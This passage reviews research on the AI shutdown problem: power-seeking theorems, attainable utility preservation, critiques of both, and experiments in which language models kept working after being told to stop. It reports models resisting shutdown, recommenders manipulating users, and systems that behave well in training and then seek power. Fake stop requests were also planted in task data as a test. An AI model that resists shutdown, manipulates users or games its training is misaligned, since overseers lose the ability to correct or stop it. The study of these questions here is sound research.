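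Farquhar and colleagues proved that this objective gives the agent no instrumental control incentive on Z. In the diagram of the objective, no directed path leads from the agent's action to Z, so there is no such incentive under Everitt and colleagues' criterion. Current-function optimisation and counterfactual reward learning are special cases of the objective. Carey and Everitt later added causal indifference to shutdown, in which the objective blocks the path from the agent's first action to the human's instruction.

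In a small worked example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. A standard agent pushes the person and earns 10. A penalty of 11 for pushing would reduce this to −1, but only if the designer had thought to set one. An agent that assumes the person stays put expects no reward from the short route, so it takes the long one and earns 1.

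When Farquhar and colleagues made that agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then deliberately took the short route. Its average return was 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty. The researchers thought adapting to accidents in this way would often be desirable. If the delicate state were an off switch, though, the agent would not break the switch, but it would take advantage if the switch broke.

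They also simulated a recommender system with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, and the designers treated users' preferences as delicate. Over 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it. They caused little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing people the same topics. Removing the incentive therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. One counterexample can show that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues knew of no general way to prove stability.

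### Manipulation as a side effect

Holtman gave an example in which removing the incentive to change users' opinions does change what a recommender shows. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one they do not click. They click on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but it changes their opinion of pandas, so they click on every later one. Five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average and five cat posts get about 0.97, so an ordinary system shows pandas. A system that ignores its effect on opinions values the panda posts at about 0.66 clicks and shows cats.

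Holtman was commenting on Armstrong and Gorman's (2021) critique, *Counterfactual control incentives*, which shows how the same remedy can fail when a system learns from data. In their example, a mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who wields an expensive mace. The player comes to overrate maces, learns to use one, and buys it. The designer tells the system to predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the mace had not changed. But every player in the data who learned to use the mace also came to overrate it. The system may therefore attribute the purchases to skill instead of opinion, predict the same sales as before, and keep matching new players with opponents who wield the mace. The theorem still holds, because the error is in the model the system learned.

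The researchers who proposed the remedy agreed that it does not rule out side effects. Armstrong thought the danger was greater, because the agent could learn to behave exactly as if it were trying to manipulate the player.

Path-specific objectives also have practical limits. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot determine the effects these objectives depend on, so a designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. The objectives can also leave an agent with nothing to do. In one game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), an agent could earn reward only by influencing another player, and the agent trained with a path-specific objective learned nothing.

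Holding a person's preferences fixed can itself be harmful. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a therapy chatbot that serves its user's initial preferences and so encourages unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. Each either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is so cautious that the AI's best action is often to do nothing.

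## Theorems that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown, 2019 to 2022

A causal diagram can show whether a particular design could give an agent a reason to interfere with its off switch. Omohundro and Bostrom had claimed more broadly that agents with very different goals would share this reason. Testing that claim requires counting how many goals make avoiding shutdown optimal.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) made an early attempt at a proof in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divided the universe into regions and let the agent's resources determine what it can do in each one. They proved that if the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, but resources from there would allow a better outcome elsewhere than it could otherwise reach, then every optimal plan extracts resources from that region. In their toy universe, each region is a row of bits. The agent gains a unit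 of energy by permanently scrambling a bit, spends a unit to turn a 0 into a 1, and wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If enough 0s exist elsewhere, it scrambles all or all but one of the bits in a region it doesn't care about. It also changes the regions it does care about, leaving at most one 0 in each.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems concern resources rather than shutdown. They conceded that their model could represent self-preservation only crudely, for example by removing the agent's effective actions once certain regions reach certain states. Turner and colleagues started instead from an ordinary MDP, with no built-in notion of a resource. Their paper was first released in 2019 and appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021.

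### An example with eight states

In their main example, an agent begins in a state called Start here, and can do one of three things:

- It can shut down, which takes it to the state Off for good.
- It can go left, through an entrance, to L1 or L2. It can stay in L1 or move from there to L2, but from L2 it must return to L1 on the next step.
- It can go right, through another entrance, to R1 or R2. It can stay in either of these or move between them.

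The agent can never return to Start or change rooms. It collects a state's reward on every step it spends there.

A visit distribution lists how many steps a policy spends in each state, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. With γ = 0.5, an agent that starts in L1 and stays there makes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 discounted visits to L1. An agent that starts in L1 and alternates between L1 and L2 makes 4/3 discounted visits to L1 and 2/3 to L2. The policy's value is the sum of each state's discounted visits times its reward.

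Turner and colleagues treated the visit distributions available from a state as the agent's options there. The agent has one option at Off, two at L1, and three at R1: stay, alternate between R1 and R2, or move to R2 and stay. Alternating is never better than both of the other options, so the theorems do not need to include it.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues took power to mean the ability to achieve a range of goals. They defined

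POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where R is a reward function, V*(s) is the value of the best policy for R from state s, and E is an average over many reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the discounted total into an average per step.

Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. One such number averages 1/2, and the higher of two averages 2/3. The POWER of three states is then as follows:

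| State | What the best policy collects from the next step on | POWER | POWER at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | The reward of Off | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| L1 | The higher of two rewards on the first, third and later odd steps, and the reward of L1 on even steps | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.61 |
| R1 | The higher of two rewards on every step | 2/3 | 0.67 |

L1 has almost as much POWER as R1 when γ is near 0, because the agent cares only about the next step and can reach two states from either one. As γ approaches 1, L1's POWER falls towards 7/12 (about 0.58), because a patient agent loses more from being unable to stay in L2.

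These values depend on which reward functions are averaged. If all of them give reward only for being in Off, then Off has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a definition of "most reward functions" that did not depend on one chosen distribution.

### What "most reward functions" means

Their solution was to take any reward function and reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many of the reassigned functions support the claim as contradict it. Turner and colleagues write this relation as ≥most. It also works for distributions over reward functions, whose rewards can be permuted in the same way.

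Suppose two of the eight states are worth 1 and the other six are worth 0, and the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. The two 1s can go in 28 different places:

| Comparison | Favours the first | Favours the second | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going right or going left | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Staying on or shutting down | 18 | 4 | 6 |

In any such count, at least as many reward functions favour going right as going left. The proof uses a single permutation, which swaps the rewards of the two entrances, of L1 and R1, and of L2 and R2. Everything the agent can do on the left has a counterpart on the right. Suppose a reward function favours going left. After the swap, the right side offers at least what the left side offered before, and the left side offers no more than the right side offered before, so going right is better. Repeating the swap restores the original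 function, so no two functions that favour the left turn into the same function that favours the right.

In the example, the swap matches each of the 9 placements that favour the left with one that favours the right. The remaining 2 placements put one 1 in L2 and the other in R1 or R2. They favour the right because the agent cannot stay in L2, so it can earn 1 on every step on the right but only on every other step on the left.

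### The main results

Let F(s) be the set of visit distributions available from state s. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping some pairs of states turns every member of F(s′) into a member of F(s). Turner and colleagues proved that:

- **More options tend to mean more POWER.** For every γ, POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) whenever F(s) contains a copy of F(s′).
- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Suppose the visit distributions available after action a contain a copy of those available after a′, and the agent can reach the states involved only through these two actions. Then P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal) for every γ.
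- **With average reward, optimal policies tend to end up in larger sets of final states.** If a set D of long-run patterns of behaviour contains a copy of another set D′, then P(D contains an optimal pattern) ≥most P(D′ contains one), provided that the two sets share no states with the other patterns that matter.

In the last result, a long-run pattern is the share of time a policy eventually spends in each state, such as all of it in R1 or half each in L1 and L2. Staying in Off is one pattern, and the agent has several others, so optimal policies tend to end up elsewhere. Because an agent can't leave Off, those policies must never enter it. This last step doesn't apply to a state the agent can leave. A robot that maximises average reward will tend not to idle forever in one particular spot in a room, but it may well pass through that spot.

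Turner and colleagues also applied the result to Pac-Man, ignoring the game's normal score. In the position they considered, going left leads into a ghost and ends the game, while other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to go left, though few of them resemble the normal score.

The restriction to average reward matters for shutdown. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) applies the result about keeping options open to the eight-state example, and wrongly concludes that going left beats shutting down for most reward functions at every discount rate. An agent that shuts down is in Off from the next step onwards, whereas one that goes left must first pass through the entrance, so the left side contains no copy of shutting down. Suppose one state is worth 0, the other seven are worth 1, and γ is below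 1. Shutting down beats going left in two cases, when the 0 is at the left entrance or in L1, and going left beats shutting down in only one, when the 0 is in Off. With average reward, a single bad step at the entrance no longer matters, and each choice wins in one case.

Turner and colleagues proved that an action that strictly gains POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1, meaning the agent is very patient but still discounts the future. They left a similar proof about the probability that an action is optimal to later work.

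Moving to the state with more POWER can also be less likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between a state with POWER 3/4 and a state with POWER 2/3. The first state offers every final outcome that matters from the second, plus one more. But choosing the second is optimal with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour unless the agent wants the extra outcome.

### What the theorems leave open

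The theorems cover exactly optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that many real tasks are only partly observable and that trained policies are rarely optimal. Irregular randomness in an environment can also break the exact symmetry the proofs require.

POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal. This would imply, oddly, that everyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore gave a second definition based on the policies that an agent knows. If an agent could reach five final states but knows how to reach only three, this measure gives 3/4 for the uniform rewards used above, and it rises to 5/6 when the agent learns how to reach the other two.

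Counting permutations weights them all equally, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this but thought it might still be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. They conjectured that patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but said they did not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power from others. They also said their results do not prove that hypothetical superintelligent agents will seek power. Thorstad disputes that the theorems support predictions of catastrophe. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the general claim but perhaps little use for it in making predictions.

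### Agents that do not optimise

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They simplified Pac-Man's choice to three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. For each of four decision rules, the table shows how many assignments make the agent more likely to survive than to die, and how many do the opposite:

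| Decision rule | Survival likelier | Death likelier | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random, strongly favouring higher utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Even an agent that tries to do as badly as possible usually survives, because two of the three outcomes require survival.

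The property these rules share is retargetability. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that a rule with settings θ, such as a utility function, picks an outcome in set A. The rule is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that

p(A | θ) > p(B | θ) implies p(B | φθ) > p(A | φθ).

Whenever the settings favour A, the permutation changes them into settings that favour B. If n different permutations do this, and they never produce the same new settings twice, then at least n times as many permutations of any θ favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2, because whenever the ghost has the highest utility, swapping its utility with that of either fruit makes survival the best choice.

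This answered the 2021 paper's question of whether more copies of a set of options would mean a stronger tendency. If the outcomes of going right contain 500 copies of the outcomes of going left, then going right is better for at least 500 times as many permutations as going left is.

Turner and Tadepalli proved that the theorem covers any rule whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. This includes taking the best of k randomly drawn outcomes and satisficing (accepting any outcome above a threshold). It includes quantilization only when the agent chooses from the top fraction of a uniform distribution over outcomes, and does not automatically extend to quantilizers that start from a trusted policy. A rule that always picks the ghost is not retargetable, because changing the utilities never changes its choice.

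The conclusion also depends on what the permutations rearrange. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* gives the player five possible opening moves. Suppose that only one of them, climbing down a ladder, avoids death. If the agent is rewarded for the moves themselves, most permutations of the rewards favour a fatal move. If it is rewarded for what the screen shows much later, most permutations favour climbing down, because most of the possible screens appear only if the player is alive. Turner and Tadepalli considered an agent less worrying, but also less useful, if it can be retargeted only between immediate actions.

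Turner and Tadepalli used the same game to argue that better training methods are more retargetable. DQN, an early deep-learning version of Q-learning, never learns to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards can make it leave. A method that explores further may stay in the first room because a key there earns more than a sword elsewhere, but swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. They speculated that sufficiently capable training methods would produce agents that seek power for most settings of the reward function.

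That step requires more than the theorem. The training process has to be retargetable, so changing the reward must change, in the right way, what the trained agent pursues. Turner and Tadepalli noted that a trained agent might not be trying to maximise its reward. They also did not see how to apply the theorem to partly observable environments with infinitely many states.

### Attainable utility preservation

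Turner proposed a way to make agents more cautious before the first of these theorems. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019; published 2020) introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which is meant to prevent an agent with a faulty reward function from doing lasting damage before its designers can correct it. AUP penalises the agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals. Breaking a vase, for example, is penalised because the agent can no longer achieve any goal that involves the vase.

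The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could earn under the i-th function after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), and

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where R is the ordinary reward and λ (lambda) sets how cautious the agent is.

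AUP is relevant to shutdown because it penalises gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals. If someone will shut the agent down if it does nothing, disabling the switch would greatly increase its ability to pursue almost every auxiliary goal. AUP penalises this increase heavily, whereas a penalty on losses alone would ignore it. If nobody is about to shut the agent down, AUP also discourages it from shutting itself down, because that would be just as large a change.

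This works only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose a single auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is on, with γ = 0.996, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because an agent pursuing the auxiliary goal would still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1. Simulating several more steps of doing nothing after each choice fixes this. The agent is then still on if it disabled the switch and off if it did not, so the penalty is close to 250.

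Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, using 30 random auxiliary functions. The agent earned 1 for finishing its task and, on a score it could not see, lost 2 for a particular side effect. It was supposed to avoid:

- pushing a crate into a corner
- bumping into a person
- disabling an off switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- blocking a pallet on its way to a person

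In the off-switch test, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so the best outcome was for it to leave the task unfinished.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with look-ahead | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without look-ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, penalising only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
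| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Ordinary Q-learning | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Relative reachability is an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. It failed the vase test because it compares the world with one in which the agent never acted and the vase broke. The agent was therefore penalised for as long as the rescued vase stayed intact, so it put the vase back on the belt. AUP normally compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes the incentive to put the vase back.

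Only two versions left the off switch alone, and both planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of a very small world. The version without look-ahead also left it alone, but only when λ was above 1. At that setting it stopped finishing its tasks, because finishing ends the episode and any chance of achieving the auxiliary goals. The planners would presumably interfere with the switch too if the shutdown were due after the last step they simulate. The tests do show that a designer need not describe the side effects in advance. In the crate test, as few as five random auxiliary functions were enough.

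In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) reported that AUP also worked in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, without sacrificing performance on the intended task. He presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says that it does not reliably prevent power-seeking. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values in the penalty with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

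## What the power-seeking theorems show about real systems

The theorems show that, in certain small worlds, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. Predicting that a real system will resist shutdown also requires showing that training produces a system that pursues a goal, that its goal favours staying on, and that the system will act on that goal when someone asks it to stop. Turner and colleagues left extending the results from optimal policies to learned ones for later work, and made no claims about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

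### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind asked whether trained agents still tend to seek power. They assumed that training gives an agent a goal, which they represented as a reward function, though not necessarily the one the developers used.

A goal is training-compatible if, in every state the agent visited during training, the action it learned is the best one for that goal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both training-compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

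Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down. The agent visits the shutdown state and collects its reward only once, but it may be able to keep returning to other states. The proof swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of one of these recurrent states.

Suppose γ is 0.9, shutting down earns 10 once, one room earns 2 per visit, and everything else earns 0. The agent can reach the room on its third step and return every second step after that. Its discounted visits add up to 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 4.3, worth about 8.5, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down earns 2 and the room is worth about 43, so the agent stays on. When the number of discounted visits is above 1, the swap always makes an agent that would have shut down stay on. With γ = 0.5, that number would be only a third, and the agent might shut down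 both before and after the swap, depending on the rewards.

If there are n such rooms, each goal that favours shutdown has n different swapped versions that favour staying on. Therefore, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals, or 90% when n is 9, lead the agent to avoid shutdown. As γ rises, more rooms pass the threshold.

The swapped goals must also be consistent with the agent's training. Krakovna and Kramar argued that they are, because the swap changes rewards only in states the agent never visited. This argument seems to require that the agent could not have reached those states during training, since a large reward there could otherwise have made a different action best.

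They listed several simplifying assumptions, including that training is equally likely to pick any of the compatible goals. They also assumed that rewards are never negative, which rules out the shutdown-seeking agents that Martin and colleagues had described, and that the agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it knows from training. Training then places no limits on what the agent values in the new situation, so the counting argument can be applied anew. This model would be a poor fit for a system that had often practised stopping on request.

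### Whether training produces such a goal

Turner later criticised how people, including himself, had interpreted the theorems. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he defined a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward. An agent like this whose task was to eat pizza would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner argued that deep reinforcement learning generally does not produce such agents, because reward only strengthens whatever computations led to it. He later specified that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which do not use a model of the world to plan.

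In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his online introduction to the theorems. He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does. He had a higher opinion of the 2022 paper with Tadepalli, which moved away from optimal policies. He has also written that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems.

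Krakovna and Kramar do not assume that an agent pursues its training reward, so Turner raised a different objection in an online exchange with Krakovna. He had studied a network trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always near the top-right corner. Countless goals were consistent with that training, including ones that value only the bottom-left square in any new maze. If training produced one of these goals at random, the mouse would rarely head for the cheese or the top right in new mazes. But it tended to go to the top right and to pursue the cheese more strongly once there, much as Turner had predicted.

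Krakovna replied that the random draw was meant to predict only an agent's tendency to seek power, not everything it does in new situations. She added that goals of the kind Turner described would probably encourage power-seeking too. Turner accepted that the conclusion followed from the assumptions but thought the assumptions improbable. He still considered power-seeking reasonably likely for other reasons. Krakovna also said that the result was meant for standard reinforcement learning, not language models.

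Turner's argument about reward also has limits. In the comments on his essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, one critic pointed out that some designs do search directly for plans with high reward. Turner agreed that AIXI does so in theory, but thought this was a poor use of computing power. Another critic argued that if a design is unsafe even when training works perfectly, imperfect training is unlikely to make it safe. This is a good reason to study optimal agents, but it doesn't show how likely a trained agent is to resist shutdown. When a commenter asked about very long training on the outcomes of tasks, Turner conceded that training for agency might well produce agency.

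*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo and colleagues, gives a reason to expect training to favour power-seeking goals. A system with undesirable goals might behave well while it expected people to penalise bad behaviour. It would earn high reward, and training would reinforce the goals behind its good behaviour. Once it noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly. This argument describes how training could select for such goals, rather than treating goals as randomly drawn, but it applies only to a system that already has them and understands its situation.

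### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* raised three challenges to the power-seeking theorems. An earlier version, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), raised five. As in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he stressed that agents weigh several goals against each other. For example, money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

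One objection to using the theorems to predict catastrophe is that they support the wrong premise. To show that AI threatens humanity, one has to establish that agents are likely to pursue their goals to the point of disempowering people. Shutdown avoidance would explain why such an agent is hard to stop, but not why it would try to disempower anyone. An agent can seek POWER to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. The objection is strong, but it does not affect the narrower claim that agents tend to avoid shutdown.

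Another challenge concerns how the theorems count. Thorstad replaced the single state Off with Dreamland, a network of states among which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. Take the eight-state example, give Dreamland ten states, and suppose the agent maximises its average reward. If one state in the whole world is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the possible positions of the 1 divide as follows:

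| Alternative to staying on | Favours the alternative | Favours staying on | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off, a single state | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Dreamland, ten states | 10 | 4 | 3 |

The reasoning that led Turner and colleagues to conclude that most agents avoid Off also implies that most agents will now enter Dreamland and stay there. Thorstad argued that this leaves defenders of the theorems with two bad options. If they accept the conclusion, designers can remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, they give up the counting argument, because the number of states no longer determines what the agent will do.

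Defenders have a good argument that Dreamland would not remove the danger. Dreamland has to run on a computer, and if people can cut the power, it has an exit to Off. Most reward functions would then favour keeping the computer running, so the agent would be harmless only as long as it could not act on the outside world.

Defenders can also count only the differences that matter to the agent. If it values all ten dream states equally, Dreamland counts as one state and the original ratio of 4 to 1 returns. But they must then show that trained agents distinguish among the many outcomes of staying on. They can't show this from the structure of the environment, because it depends on what the agents learn. Turner and Tadepalli had found the same dependence in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the result changed with what the permutations rearranged.

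Thorstad's remaining challenge is that permuting an agent's values doesn't show how that agent behaves. He imagined an agent that values Off at 3, the two states of the left room at 2 each, the two states of the right room at 1 each, and everything else at 0. It acts on these values, so it shuts itself down. Yet if it maximises average reward, 1,210 of the 1,680 distinct ways to rearrange the values favour staying on, while 321 favour shutting down and 149 make no difference.

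The number of possible arrangements of an agent's values would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with a different one. Thorstad thought this implausible for a capable learner with reasonable training. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it isn't just luck that these values aren't reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more arrangements that favour crime, but hardly makes him more likely to commit a crime.

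However, Thorstad's confidence in training also needs evidence. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it said no on moral grounds. This shows that the model could identify the right answer, but it does not show what the model would do during a task.

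The claim that AI systems will seek power can also be defended without counting reward functions. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith argued that a system that plans strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives will by default have incentives to seek power. He also considered the possibility that it may not be very hard for developers to train this tendency away. In this version of the argument, the main question is how often training leaves a system with problematic objectives, which the theorems do not address.

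### When more power predicts a choice

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined agents with randomly selected desires in *Instrumental Divergence*. According to Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gallow found that such agents are biased towards keeping their present desires and towards choices that leave them more choices later, though neither is guaranteed. Gallow found no similar bias towards survival. An observer should give no better than even odds that such an agent will act to promote its survival. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argued that disempowering people may not keep an agent's options open, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

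Clark replied that the incentive to avoid shutdown arises for any goal that takes time to achieve, as it did for the chess robot, so it doesn't depend on any distribution over goals. The argument applies to agents that treat their goal as settled and see no benefit in being corrected, so it doesn't cover the uncertain robot in the off-switch game. Clark conceded that predicting behaviour requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction.

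Tarsney looked for a general version of the claim that avoids the special assumptions of MDPs. In his model, an agent makes a finite series of choices, with chance events in between, and cares only about the final outcome. Its utility function is random, in the sense that every reassignment of the same utilities to different outcomes is equally likely. He measured the power of a position by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about from it, and proved that:

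- If a position offers every distribution that another offers and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose it.
- If it extends the other's range in every direction, a random agent is almost certain to choose it.
- If it offers only a relabelled copy of the other's range plus something extra, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it, but not always more likely.

Survival usually falls under the first or second result. A dead agent can bring about only one distribution, and a living one could bring about the same distribution by doing nothing. Tarsney noted that this is somewhat idealised. It leaves out, for example, agents that care whether they are running, because for them doing nothing differs from being off.

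Many other choices cannot be ranked this way. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent is choosing between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Rule one out | Make one likelier |
|---|---|---|
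| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the first position and the hard-to-please agent prefers the second. Tarsney proved that, without more information about a random agent's goals, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which position the agent is more likely to choose.

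Tarsney concluded that the claim about power is most informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent in his model would want such power, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt required large sacrifices. The claim predicts much less in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Tarsney did not argue that the goals of real AI systems are random or nearly random.

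### Language models that are told to stop

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish have also tested directly whether language models stop when told to. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that the next step would shut them down. They released the study in 2025 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown and continued with the problems in 88% to 95% of trials.

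Clearer instructions greatly reduced the rate. An instruction to comply with shutdown lowered it to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Explaining that this applied even if shutdown interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered the rate to 2%.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of DeepMind's interpretability team ran a follow-up in 2025 with three leading models. The models stopped resisting shutdown when they were told what to do to let it go ahead. They also stopped when they were told that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable model, which would have given a model that valued its own survival more reason to resist. The original behaviour therefore looks more like confusion about which instruction to follow than self-preservation, at least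 in these models.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of situations by inserting a request to stop into recordings of software tasks and observing how a model responded. The 63,000 trials covered seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions from three collections, six kinds of request and ten points in each recording. Models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator.

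The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of trials on the three collections. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of command-line tasks. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of trials without the signature check. In a further test, they hid a fake request in data that the model read during its task, where the right response was to keep working. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were as follows:

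| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without signature check | Stopped on a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

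Some of what looks like resistance is caution about who is giving the order. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason models gave for not stopping was suspicion of the request (39% of cases). The models that stopped most readily for fake requests were also among those that most often obeyed real ones.

Caution does not explain every failure to comply, since in recordings of real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature. Models often said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. One order to stop mentioned that the token budget was running out, and Kimi K3 took the order as a reason to work faster. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, and in about half of the failures on SWE-bench Verified, the third collection, the model gave no reason.

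Biyani and colleagues cited the power-seeking theorems as one reason to expect resistance, but neither their results nor those of Schlatter and colleagues test the theorems. The theorems compare many goals in a fixed environment, while these experiments gave each model a task and a conflicting instruction. High compliance doesn't refute a claim about most reward functions, because developers did not choose these models' training at random. A model that finishes its task after being told to stop doesn't confirm the claim either, because it may have misread its instructions or given the task too much priority.

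The results are more directly relevant to the steps between the theorems and real systems. They are evidence against the simple prediction that capable models will generally resist shutdown, and they support Thorstad's view that training and clear instructions matter a great deal. They also show that a model can correctly identify a shutdown request as genuine and still continue, so identifying what people want does not guarantee compliance.

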